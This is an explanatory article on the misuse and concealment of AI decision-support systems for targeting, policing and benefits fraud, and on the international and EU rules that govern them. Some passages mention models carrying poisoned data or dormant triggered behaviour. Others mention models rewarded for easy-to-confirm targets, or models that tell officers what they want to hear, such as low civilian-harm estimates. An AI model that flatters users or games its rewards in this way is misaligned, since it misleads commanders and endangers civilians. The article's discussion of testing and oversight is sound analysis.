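# Preventing the misuse of AI decision-support systems, and detecting covert ones

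## What decision-support AI is and how it can be misused

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends, ranks or predicts, while a person formally makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to find and prioritise targets, police and intelligence services use them to single out people for attention, and benefits offices use them to choose which claims to check for fraud. The organisation that runs a system is its operator, and the company that built it is its supplier. Because a person signs off each decision, governments have given these systems less attention than machines that act alone. The systems still raise two problems: how to stop operators and outsiders from misusing them, and how to find those that operators have hidden from oversight bodies.

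### Support, autonomy and automation

Decision support is older than modern AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that uses a fixed formula to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, so the same inputs always give the same answer. Newer systems use machine learning to find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and even specialists may struggle to trace how such a system produced its output from its input. Some systems only collect and present data, others predict what is likely to happen or recommend a course of action, and many do all three.

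*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) found no single clear definition in the literature and instead listed six functions: taking in data, generating insights for a particular user, letting users build their own displays, automating the steps that carry out a decision, sharing a common picture, and connecting directly to other systems. Automating the steps that follow a decision goes somewhat beyond giving advice. Nadibaidze and her co-authors distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the person's role, when in some cases the software seems to weaken that role.

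The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, defines such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed on a definition in September 2026. Woodcock's *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (2023) reports a conference panel at which the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska said that a decision-making system can connect data processing to the use of force, while a decision-support system needs a human to turn its output into action. The same distinction applies in civilian government, where software that stops a benefit payment with no official involved is fully automated decision-making, while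 software that advises an official to stop it is decision support.

Military decision-support systems can also be used in more phases of targeting than autonomous weapons can. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only during the mission, while decision support can be used in every phase, though using it to set goals is still mostly an aspiration.

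Some equipment is hard to classify as either decision support or an autonomous weapon. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which a soldier decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it fires without a soldier's decision. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category depends on configuration, rules of engagement and command as much as on the machine. The chair of the UN talks took a different view in September 2026. According to the UN's machine-generated transcript of the session, the chair said that the agreed definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. On that reading, a Patriot battery would seem to meet the definition in either mode, unless one of the definition's exclusions applies. Software that only draws up target lists would fall outside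 the definition, however strongly it influences the attack.

### One request, from data to approval

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes an invented but realistic case. Intelligence analysts ask a system to identify and prioritise targets in their area. It combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement. Before any analyst looks at a target, the system has already determined which pieces of evidence belong together and which to ignore.

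The analysts then receive a ranked list of sites. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources, and an estimate of collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians and civilian buildings. The ranking strongly influences which sites are chosen, because people start at the top and may never reach the bottom. Sites that scored too low to make the list are not discussed.

A targeting analyst picks one target and asks the system for ways to strike it. The system pairs the available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions, looking for combinations that reduce the risk to civilians and friendly forces. Those aims can conflict, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each. If the weights are built into the software, an engineer or planner may have set them months before anyone knew of this target. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher on the panel that Woodcock recorded, argued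 that a system may calculate safety or mission effectiveness, but that the commander should decide how to trade one off against the other.

Now the target prepares to move. The analyst asks for new options that use only forces already in position. The system returns a revised plan, a note that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and a new damage estimate. The analyst, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians, and the commander approves or rejects the plan.

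Formally, the commander makes the decision only at this point, and can still say no. But the same system has produced the candidate target, the plan and the estimate of harm, and the commander may have only minutes to check them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Blanchard and Bruun point out that when an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system hurts someone only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Preventing harm then depends on whether that person can challenge the output, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, makes this harder.

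The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for intelligence and targeting, works in much the same way. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes it in detail. In 2024, Maven drew on 179 data sources at the US command for the Middle East. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. The user selects one, an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), American officials relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

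The pace leaves little time for checking. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and 5,000 a day afterwards. At that rate, one target every 17 seconds, 100 reviewers on duty at all times would have less than half an hour for each. The 5,000 figure is Maven's capacity, not the number of strikes approved, but Manson also reports that the ability to verify and cross-check is eroding.

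The same thing can happen in a civilian agency. Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims a month and has staff to examine 2,000. A model scores every claim for likely fraud, and officials open the 2,000 with the highest scores. They decide each case by hand, perhaps correctly every time. But if the model inflates the scores of single parents enough, they will face most of the investigations, and no official will see the other 98,000 files, which would reveal the imbalance.

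### Four kinds of misuse

Misuse means using a system for an unlawful or unauthorised purpose, or outside the conditions for which it was approved. A wrong answer that someone acts on in good faith is an error, however terrible the result. After an event such as the bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 170 people by Klare's account, investigators have to establish whether they are dealing with misuse or error.

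In the simplest misuse, which needs no technical skill, an authorised user pursues an unlawful purpose. A police officer might use a crime-analysis tool to follow a political opponent. An unlawful purpose can also be built into the software. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross gave the panel the example of forces that target men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area. Those facts alone are not a lawful basis for an attack, and a model that learns this pattern from past strikes learns an unlawful practice. Later users see a score and may not know what rule produced it.

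In other cases the purpose is lawful but the use goes beyond what anyone approved. A system can take on new uses without being misused. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), the Pentagon now uses Maven for logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting as well as targeting, and its AI chief announced this openly. It would be misuse if staff extended a system's use without permission, for instance by using a list meant for further surveillance as an arrest list. There are technical as well as legal reasons to limit a system's scope. Blanchard and Bruun note that AI systems are prone to fail at tasks or in settings that differ from those their designers had in mind, so unapproved uses are usually untested too.

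Outsiders can misuse a system by stealing it or tampering with it. A thief who copies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can run the model without the supplier's controls. Tampering changes what a system does while its operator keeps using it, so the operator may unknowingly carry out someone else's purpose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe adversaries who corrupt the training data, feed false sensor readings to a system in the field, or plant behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears.

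Finally, an operator can hide a system from oversight. The system may be accurate, and its use might have been approved if the operator had asked. But hiding it prevents any watchdog, meaning a body outside the operator's chain of command that checks its conduct, from finding out. Concealment often accompanies an unlawful purpose or an unapproved use, because people who expect a refusal have a reason not to ask.

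### Why capable systems raise the stakes

In exercises, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 staff instead of more than 2,000, according to CSIS and to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. This suggests that a small group can now do analysis that used to need a large one. It does not mean that armies can shrink a hundredfold, because the comparison is between an exercise and a war and covers only one part of a headquarters.

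Large staffs are expensive, but they also act as a check, because each analyst who handles an unlawful order might refuse, report or leak it. A commander who needs 2,000 people has to persuade or deceive far more than one who needs 20. The need for labour also used to limit the scale of abuse. According to Tech Brew, a former Israeli military chief said that one AI system could generate around 100 targets a day, when about 50 a year had been usual. That is roughly 700 times as many, an increase no army could have achieved by hiring more people.

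How much protection objectors ever gave is open to dispute. Google helped to build Project Maven, the programme from which the Smart System came, and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place, and by May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion. The protest made the project public and the Pentagon lost a partner, but the work continued. AI also does not remove people altogether. Nadibaidze and her colleagues record that thousands helped to label and sort the data for Maven in its early days. But labellers and engineers seldom see what a commander later does with the finished system, so they are poorly placed to object to a particular use. A platform with tens of thousands of users, like Maven, would be very hard to conceal, so a small unit running its own copy of a capable model is more worrying.

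### Four ways to be covert

A system is covert if its operator or the operator's staff hide its existence, purpose or relevant function from the bodies meant to oversee it. In the simplest case, nobody tells the overseers that the system exists. It is not listed in any register or mentioned in any briefing, so an inspector would not know what to ask for.

In the second case, the overseers know about the system but not what it is used for. An agency might say a tool is for planning patrols but use it to map a protest movement. An engineer who examined the software might find nothing wrong, because the same code can do both. The evidence is in the searches people run and what they do with the results.

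With a hidden function, the software itself can do something that the overseers don't know about. A government might declare an air-defence system as purely manual when it also has an automatic firing mode. A model might have a planted behaviour of the kind that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, which the operator might not know about either. Someone has to test the system or take it apart to find such a function, because reading the operator's policies will not expose it.

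In the fourth case, staff use a tool that their organisation never approved, often without intending to deceive anyone. For example, an analyst might paste case files into a commercial chatbot to get a summary and a recommendation. The agency's leaders may then tell a watchdog that they have no such system, and believe it.

A system can be secret from the public without being covert. Militaries classify much of what they do, but a system is declared if they explain it to a legislative committee with the power to question them. Much of Maven's documentation remains unpublished, yet the Pentagon names the system in its budget request. It is less clear whether the National Security Agency's Skynet programme was covert. The programme reportedly collected mobile-phone records from Pakistan and scored people by how closely their travel and contacts resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups.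 Its scores reportedly informed drone strikes, probably alongside other intelligence. The agency had plainly kept Skynet from the public before The Intercept published leaked documents about it in 2015, but the leak alone does not establish whether the agency had also kept it from its overseers. Conversely, the public may know about a system while the committee responsible for it does not know about its most important function.

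Guardrails are the rules, technical limits and checks that keep a system within its permitted uses. International guidelines and suppliers' restrictions mainly address unlawful purposes. Safety standards and human review mainly address use beyond the approved scope, and cybersecurity mainly addresses theft and tampering. Disclosure rules and outside monitoring address concealment, but a watchdog can monitor only systems that someone has declared or discovered.

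## International guidelines and what they bind states to do

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds armed forces whatever software they use. Commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions before an attack, even when software suggests the target. Governments disagree about whether those duties are enough for AI. Since 2019 they have produced further texts, most of them voluntary. The one treaty among them does not cover national defence, and none of the texts gives outsiders the right to inspect a military system.

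### Voluntary texts on military AI

In 2023 the United States drew up the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an early set of commitments. Dozens of governments endorsed it, many of them American allies, but China and Russia did not. The endorsing governments agreed to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems for explicit and well-defined purposes, train staff to guard against automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The commitments apply to military AI in general, so they cover programs that rank targets as well as weapons that fire at them. They are not legally binding, and each government judges its own compliance.

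The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) involve companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. Delegates met in The Hague in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. China endorsed the text from The Hague but not the one from Seoul. REAIM (2026) published the text from Spain, *Pathways to Action*, without a list of endorsing states. *Pathways to Action* specifically addresses decision-support systems, which it says "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement".

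Some of its advice would help an investigator reconstruct who saw what, and when, after a bad strike. Armed forces should keep audit trails, set up incident reporting, and limit each system to the uses they have tested it for. But the delegates framed the whole text as an invitation, and softened many points with "consider" or "encourage". Governments may share information about their policies and legal reviews "where consistent with national security", and may explore visits to each other's facilities "where feasible", but none has to declare which systems it runs.

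In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain. The Netherlands and South Korea put it forward, and it received 159 votes in favour and two against, with five abstentions, according to HCSS, a Dutch think tank. The United States co-sponsored the draft, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). The resolution led to a report by the secretary-general, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), which summarises governments' submissions on the opportunities and dangers.

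A year later, the successor, resolution 80/58, won 167 votes (Small Wars Journal, 2026), but the United States had changed sides. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) lists the five opponents in committee as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution only urged states to address the issue and scheduled three days of talks.

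Those talks took place in Geneva in June 2026. The UN's disarmament office had published an agenda that included decision-support systems in a session on how armed forces deploy and use AI (UNODA, 2026). *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia opposed anything binding, and the participants largely agreed only that more talks would be useful.

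Resolutions of this kind are recommendations and create no legal duty, however strong their wording. The NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026) reproduces another resolution from 2025, in which the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control of the command and communications systems for nuclear weapons. The United States voted against that resolution.

### The weapons talks of November 2026

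Autonomous weapons are the area where governments have come closest to agreeing on binding rules. Governments negotiate these rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties can add protocols on particular weapons, and last did so in 2003. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, then proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft ready by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries in a General Assembly committee voted in favour of negotiating an instrument. Nine abstained, and Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United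 States voted against.

Schialer's proposal came before the convention's review conference in Geneva in mid-November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a critic's account of how it was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. Overnight on Friday, the "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m., the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

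According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and governments will decide whether it is legally binding only after the drafting ends. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules and says around 100 countries wanted them. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks.

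Even the treaty the majority wanted would have done little about decision support, because the expert group's definition excludes software that only draws up target lists. There may also be a loophole for weapons that rely on such lists. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe a dispute over the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted the rules to cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, while New Zealand, Switzerland and others feared this would narrow the scope too much. If one program identifies the targets and a separate weapon only selects among them and attacks, a government could argue that neither is an autonomous weapon.

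### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that Bessent counted it among the major achievements of Donald Trump's trip to Asia. According to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), Bessent said that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

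Bessent gave this account to CNBC after returning from Shenzhen. According to Faisal, he presented the understanding as separate from the two countries' race for AI supremacy. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

As Bessent described it, the understanding would change very little for decision support. A commander who approves a machine-made target list after a few seconds is "involved" in the decision, and it is unclear whether a single strike counts as "major". A similar earlier understanding had little visible effect on how the United States voted. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a year later, under Trump, the United States voted against the resolution on nuclear command systems. The resolution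 covered more than the decision to launch, so the vote did not formally contradict the earlier statement.

### Principles and a treaty for civilian AI

Two older sets of principles apply to AI in general. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Governments that adhere to them, including some outside the OECD, support human oversight, transparency and accountability for AI systems. The member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. It goes further than the OECD principles in saying that a human should make the final decision in matters of life and death, and that governments should not use AI for mass surveillance. Neither text is legally binding. Both organisations monitor what governments do, mainly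 through reviews and governments' own reports, but neither can inspect an AI system.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty called the Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, and binds only those who have ratified it. It defines AI to include systems that produce predictions and recommendations, so it would cover the benefits office that scores claims for fraud. A government that has ratified must assess the risks of such a system and ensure that people whose rights it seriously affects have a way to complain. Each party must also maintain a domestic oversight mechanism and report periodically to a conference of all the parties.

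The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The EU's AI Act has similar exclusions. The national security exemption is hard for watchdogs to challenge because it depends on an activity's purpose. A police force and an intelligence service might use the same software to score the same people, and the government could claim the exemption for only one of them. To dispute the claim, a watchdog would need to know what the software was for, which an operator can conceal.

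The General Assembly is also divided over civilian AI. In late November 2026 its Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI in development, so it does not cover targeting software. The reported objections were to this draft rather than to all rules for AI. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, the European Union complained that the text prejudged a separate UN process, and the United States objected that it favoured particular technologies and approaches.

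| Instrument | Who takes part | Main content | Legal force | Covers decision support? | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led Political Declaration (2023) | Dozens of states, without China or Russia | Senior oversight, testing, training, an off switch | None | Yes | Each state checks itself |
| REAIM summit texts (2023, 2024, 2026) | States that choose to endorse each text | Human judgement, audit trails, testing | None | Yes, by name in 2026 | Each state checks itself |
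| General Assembly resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 | 159 and 167 votes in favour | Reports and talks on military AI | Recommendation | Yes, in the 2026 talks | Nobody |
| Mandate under the weapons convention (2026) | 128 parties | An instrument on autonomous weapons, due by 2028 | Undecided | Mostly no | Undecided |
| Shenzhen understanding (2026) | United States and China | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Unclear | Unclear | Nobody, as far as is known |
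| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | OECD members and other adherents | Human oversight, transparency, accountability | None | Yes, mainly civilian | OECD reviews of policy |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | UNESCO member states | Human decisions on life and death, no mass surveillance | None | Yes, mainly civilian | States report on themselves |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify | Risk assessment, ways to complain | Binds parties once in force | Civilian uses, with a security exemption | National overseers and a conference of parties |

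### How human judgement can get lost on the way to a contract

Most of these texts include some version of the principle that people, not machines, should make the most serious decisions. The principle affects an officer using a decision-support system only if a government turns it into policy, and then into terms that a supplier must meet.

The international wording on human control of autonomous weapons is loose, and states disagree on whether it binds them. In 2019 the expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them. By 2025, Bruun and colleagues write, most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but disagreed on its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held that humanitarian law already requires such control, while the United States regarded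 it as useful guidance on how to comply. According to the United Nations transcript, when the group finished its work in September 2026, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard. A government that takes the American or Turkish view can relax its own policy and still consider itself within the law.

National policy can narrow the principle further. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it covers weapon systems, so a separate program that ranks targets may fall outside it. The armed forces also decide for themselves what "appropriate" means. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond and a planning staff may have days. But it also lets a commander who is short of time describe a very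 brief check as appropriate.

Procurement requirements have to be ones that a tester can measure. The delegates in Spain recommended that governments build testing into procurement and link each system to defined uses. Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* gives more practical detail, with five governance questions for officials to ask before signing a military AI contract. It includes auditability and secure decommissioning among the matters to settle.

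Speed is much easier to specify in a contract than judgement. A defence ministry might order a targeting system that can process 1,000 targets a day "with human approval of each". The supplier could meet that contract with a screen showing a score, a map and an approve button, even if an officer could not see the evidence behind the score or any evidence against it. A more careful buyer would require the screen to show both, and the system to record how long each officer spent on a case and how often officers rejected a recommendation. If those records showed that officers approved 99.8% of targets after an average of nine seconds, the ministry's own auditors would have reason to ask whether anyone was exercising judgement.

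A country that buys its system abroad may not be able to make such changes. Arguello warns that governments can become dependent on the supplier when they import the software. If only the supplier can alter the screen or read the logs, the buyer's policy on human judgement depends on a foreign company's design choices. Even with a good contract, commanders may cut the time for review or assign fewer reviewers during a war. The international texts let the right level of human involvement depend on the context, so no outsider could easily show that the commanders had broken a promise.

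### Do voluntary texts restrain anyone?

Critics say that voluntary texts without inspection restrain only governments that were already willing to behave well. They can point to the United States, which launched the Political Declaration in 2023 and co-sponsored the General Assembly's resolution in 2024, but voted against that resolution's successor in 2025, stayed away from the talks in June 2026 and opposed a binding treaty in November. Over the same period, its forces expanded their use of Maven, including in the air campaign against Iran. The declaration did not let other governments examine how the school in Minab came to be hit. This does not establish that the United States broke its commitments, which are so general that an outsider would struggle to show a breach even if there had been one.

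Legal force would solve only part of the problem. Humanitarian law already binds every army, but it does not give foreign inspectors access to targeting software. States can also leave treaties, as some European countries recently did when they withdrew from the landmine ban because of Russian threats (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Council of Europe's convention binds its parties but does not cover defence, where wrong recommendations can kill. The critics' case is therefore strongest when they ask for a treaty with inspections and a wide scope. The proposal that failed in November was about autonomous weapons and would not have opened decision-support systems to inspection.

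Defenders of the voluntary approach argue that the texts set shared expectations, build confidence between rivals, and prepare for binding rules. There is some evidence for shared expectations. Support for the General Assembly's resolution on military AI rose from 159 votes to 167 even as the United States turned against it. Most states in the expert group also agreed on one phrase for human control after years of disagreement. A government that ignores that phrase now has to explain itself to more countries than before. But the governments that have most firmly resisted the resulting rules include Russia, Israel and the United States, all of which have recent experience of war.

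Confidence-building has made less progress. Governments have sent the UN their views on military AI, and many of them discussed decision support at the June talks. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that these talks could grow into a more permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance will probably make this difficult. So far, governments have offered to share mostly policy. An army that fears a rival's targeting system learns little from the rival's statement of principles. It would be more reassured to know what the system does, how the rival tested it and who can stop it, but governments keep those details secret.

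The November 2026 conference tested the claim about preparing binding rules. The expert group had spent three years on a set of elements without deciding whether they would be binding. Before the conference, the ICRC argued that this text could be the basis for a treaty negotiation in 2027. The preparation therefore worked as its defenders said it would, until it reached a step that a few governments could veto. HCSS argues that parallel forums can reinforce one another when governments coordinate them, but a large majority in the General Assembly did not help in Geneva, where every party had to agree.

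Bruun and colleagues note that the majority might move the talks to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or outside the UN, as governments did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Either route could produce binding rules sooner, though probably without the United States or Russia. Such a treaty would again mainly restrain states willing to join, but it could have some effect on the others if it also stopped companies in member countries from supplying them.

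## Safety standards, testing and human review

The international texts call for testing and human judgement but don't specify how much of either is enough. A safety standard sets out which tests to run, what result counts as a failure and who must act on it, so that an auditor can check whether the people who build and run a system have complied. The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal requirements for decision support, but it exempts military use, and armed forces mostly write their own rules.

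### The EU's requirements, from design to use

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them, as well as several kinds of police, border and court software. A system that scores benefit claims for fraud would probably count as high-risk, even if officials decide every case by hand. A supplier can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does only narrow or preparatory work and poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people.

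The supplier must first state the system's intended purpose, then identify the risks of that use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as officials treating a high score as proof of fraud. An agency that starts using a low-risk tool for a high-risk purpose takes on the supplier's duties, which gives it a reason to keep the system to its intended purpose.

The data must be relevant, representative of the people and places where the system will operate, and as free of errors as possible. The supplier must also check the data for bias. Suppose a benefits office has investigated single parents more often than other claimants. Its records will show more proven fraud among single parents simply because officials looked there more, and a model trained on those records will give single parents higher fraud scores.

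The supplier tests the model before release, against measures and thresholds it fixed in advance. For instance, it might require that the model wrongly flag no more than 2% of honest claims in any group. If the model wrongly flags 1% of honest claims from most claimants but 6% of those from single parents, it fails. It would have passed if the supplier had looked only at the average, which would be 1.5% if one claim in ten came from a single parent.

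Once the system is in use, it must log events automatically, and the operator must keep the logs for at least six months, which may help outside auditors later. The operator must assign oversight to named staff who have the training and authority to overrule or stop the system. The Act also requires suppliers to design systems so that these staff can stay aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border agencies.

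Public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before they first use most high-risk systems, and must register many of these systems in an EU database. Suppliers must monitor performance after release and report serious incidents to a regulator, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. If they change a system substantially, they must assess it again.

### Start dates, exemptions and voluntary standards

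Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates get more time, and those used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply unless their design changes significantly. A benefits office could therefore run a biased model for more than three years before the high-risk rules applied to it, though data-protection and equality law already apply.

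The Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is a public body or a private contractor. These must be the system's only purposes, so if an army lends its analysis software to the police for ordinary law enforcement, that use falls under the Act.

Two voluntary standards overlap partly with the AI Act but carry no legal penalty. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes how an organisation should set an AI policy, assign roles, assess risks, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify the organisation's management of AI, but the certificate does not show that a particular model is accurate. The AI Risk Management Framework, published the same year by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups the work under four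 headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and offers no certificate. Both standards are more flexible than the AI Act and can apply to any sector, including defence, but they leave each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The gap in the Pentagon's rules

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, took its present form in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets once activated, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Software that gives an officer a list of targets falls outside both categories because it does not attack anything. The directive may therefore require senior officials to approve a new missile that chooses its own target before it is developed, but it does not require such approval for software that proposes coordinates for a thousand ordinary missiles.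 The software is still subject to the law of war, the ordinary rules for targeting and the Pentagon's general principles for AI.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways still called for a revision after the war with Iran began. They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, keep readable records of the model's reasoning, and have lawyers review the software as a "means or method of warfare". They also want people to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. At the pace Maven can reach, this review would take a lot of staff time and undo some of the staff savings that make the system attractive.

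Congress has dealt with part of the gap. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to form a team from across the department to assess and oversee its AI models. The team was due to be formed by June 2026 and has until June 2027 to produce a standard assessment framework, which the department must use to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. This work covers AI models generally, whether or not a system counts as a weapon. But the department will be assessing itself, and its forces used Maven in a major war before the framework existed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend paying for more testing in the meantime.

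Some faults in AI systems that recommend military targets would not show up in a simple accuracy test. Developers might accidentally reward a model for proposing targets that are easy to confirm, so that it leaves out more important ones. A model might also give officers the answers they seem to want, such as a low estimate of civilian harm when an accurate one would complicate the mission. A tester could check for this by submitting the same strike twice, once with a note that the commander is eager to proceed, and comparing the two estimates.

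*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for commanders who may not know how a system works. The first is how clearly anyone has defined what the system should and should not do. A tool that calculates what a sniper can see from a given point is easy to test, because its task is narrow and its answers can be checked with geometry. A chatbot that identifies enemy units, summarises intelligence and drafts plans is much harder to test, and its conversational style encourages officers to ask it to do things nobody has tested. Even a well-tested tool can fail in a new place. A model that learned to recognise flooded buildings in Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

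They also ask whether the data support the system's conclusions. Weather forecasters have vast records and well-understood physics, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Uprisings are far rarer, and the people involved may hide their intentions, so the evidence for predicting them is much weaker. Finally, they ask how an officer will understand the output. Probasco and colleagues compare the message "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with one that reports unrest in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs. The second message gives the officer reason to ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble this one.

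They recommend that commanders set conditions for using a system and withdraw it when the conditions change, train and qualify its users, certify whole units repeatedly, appoint an AI safety officer in each unit, and record incidents. Certifying units is useful because their practice can change while the software stays the same, which a test of the software alone would miss. They cite reports that Israeli forces supervised their Lavender and Gospel targeting systems closely before October 2023, then loosened the checks when the war in Gaza began.

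### Does human review catch mistakes?

All of these frameworks rely on a person noticing when the system is wrong. Experiments give reason to doubt that people do so consistently.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. After giving a first answer, some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could increase automation bias by teaching officers enough to trust a system but not enough to doubt it. However, the participants were members of the public,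 and no lives depended on their answers.

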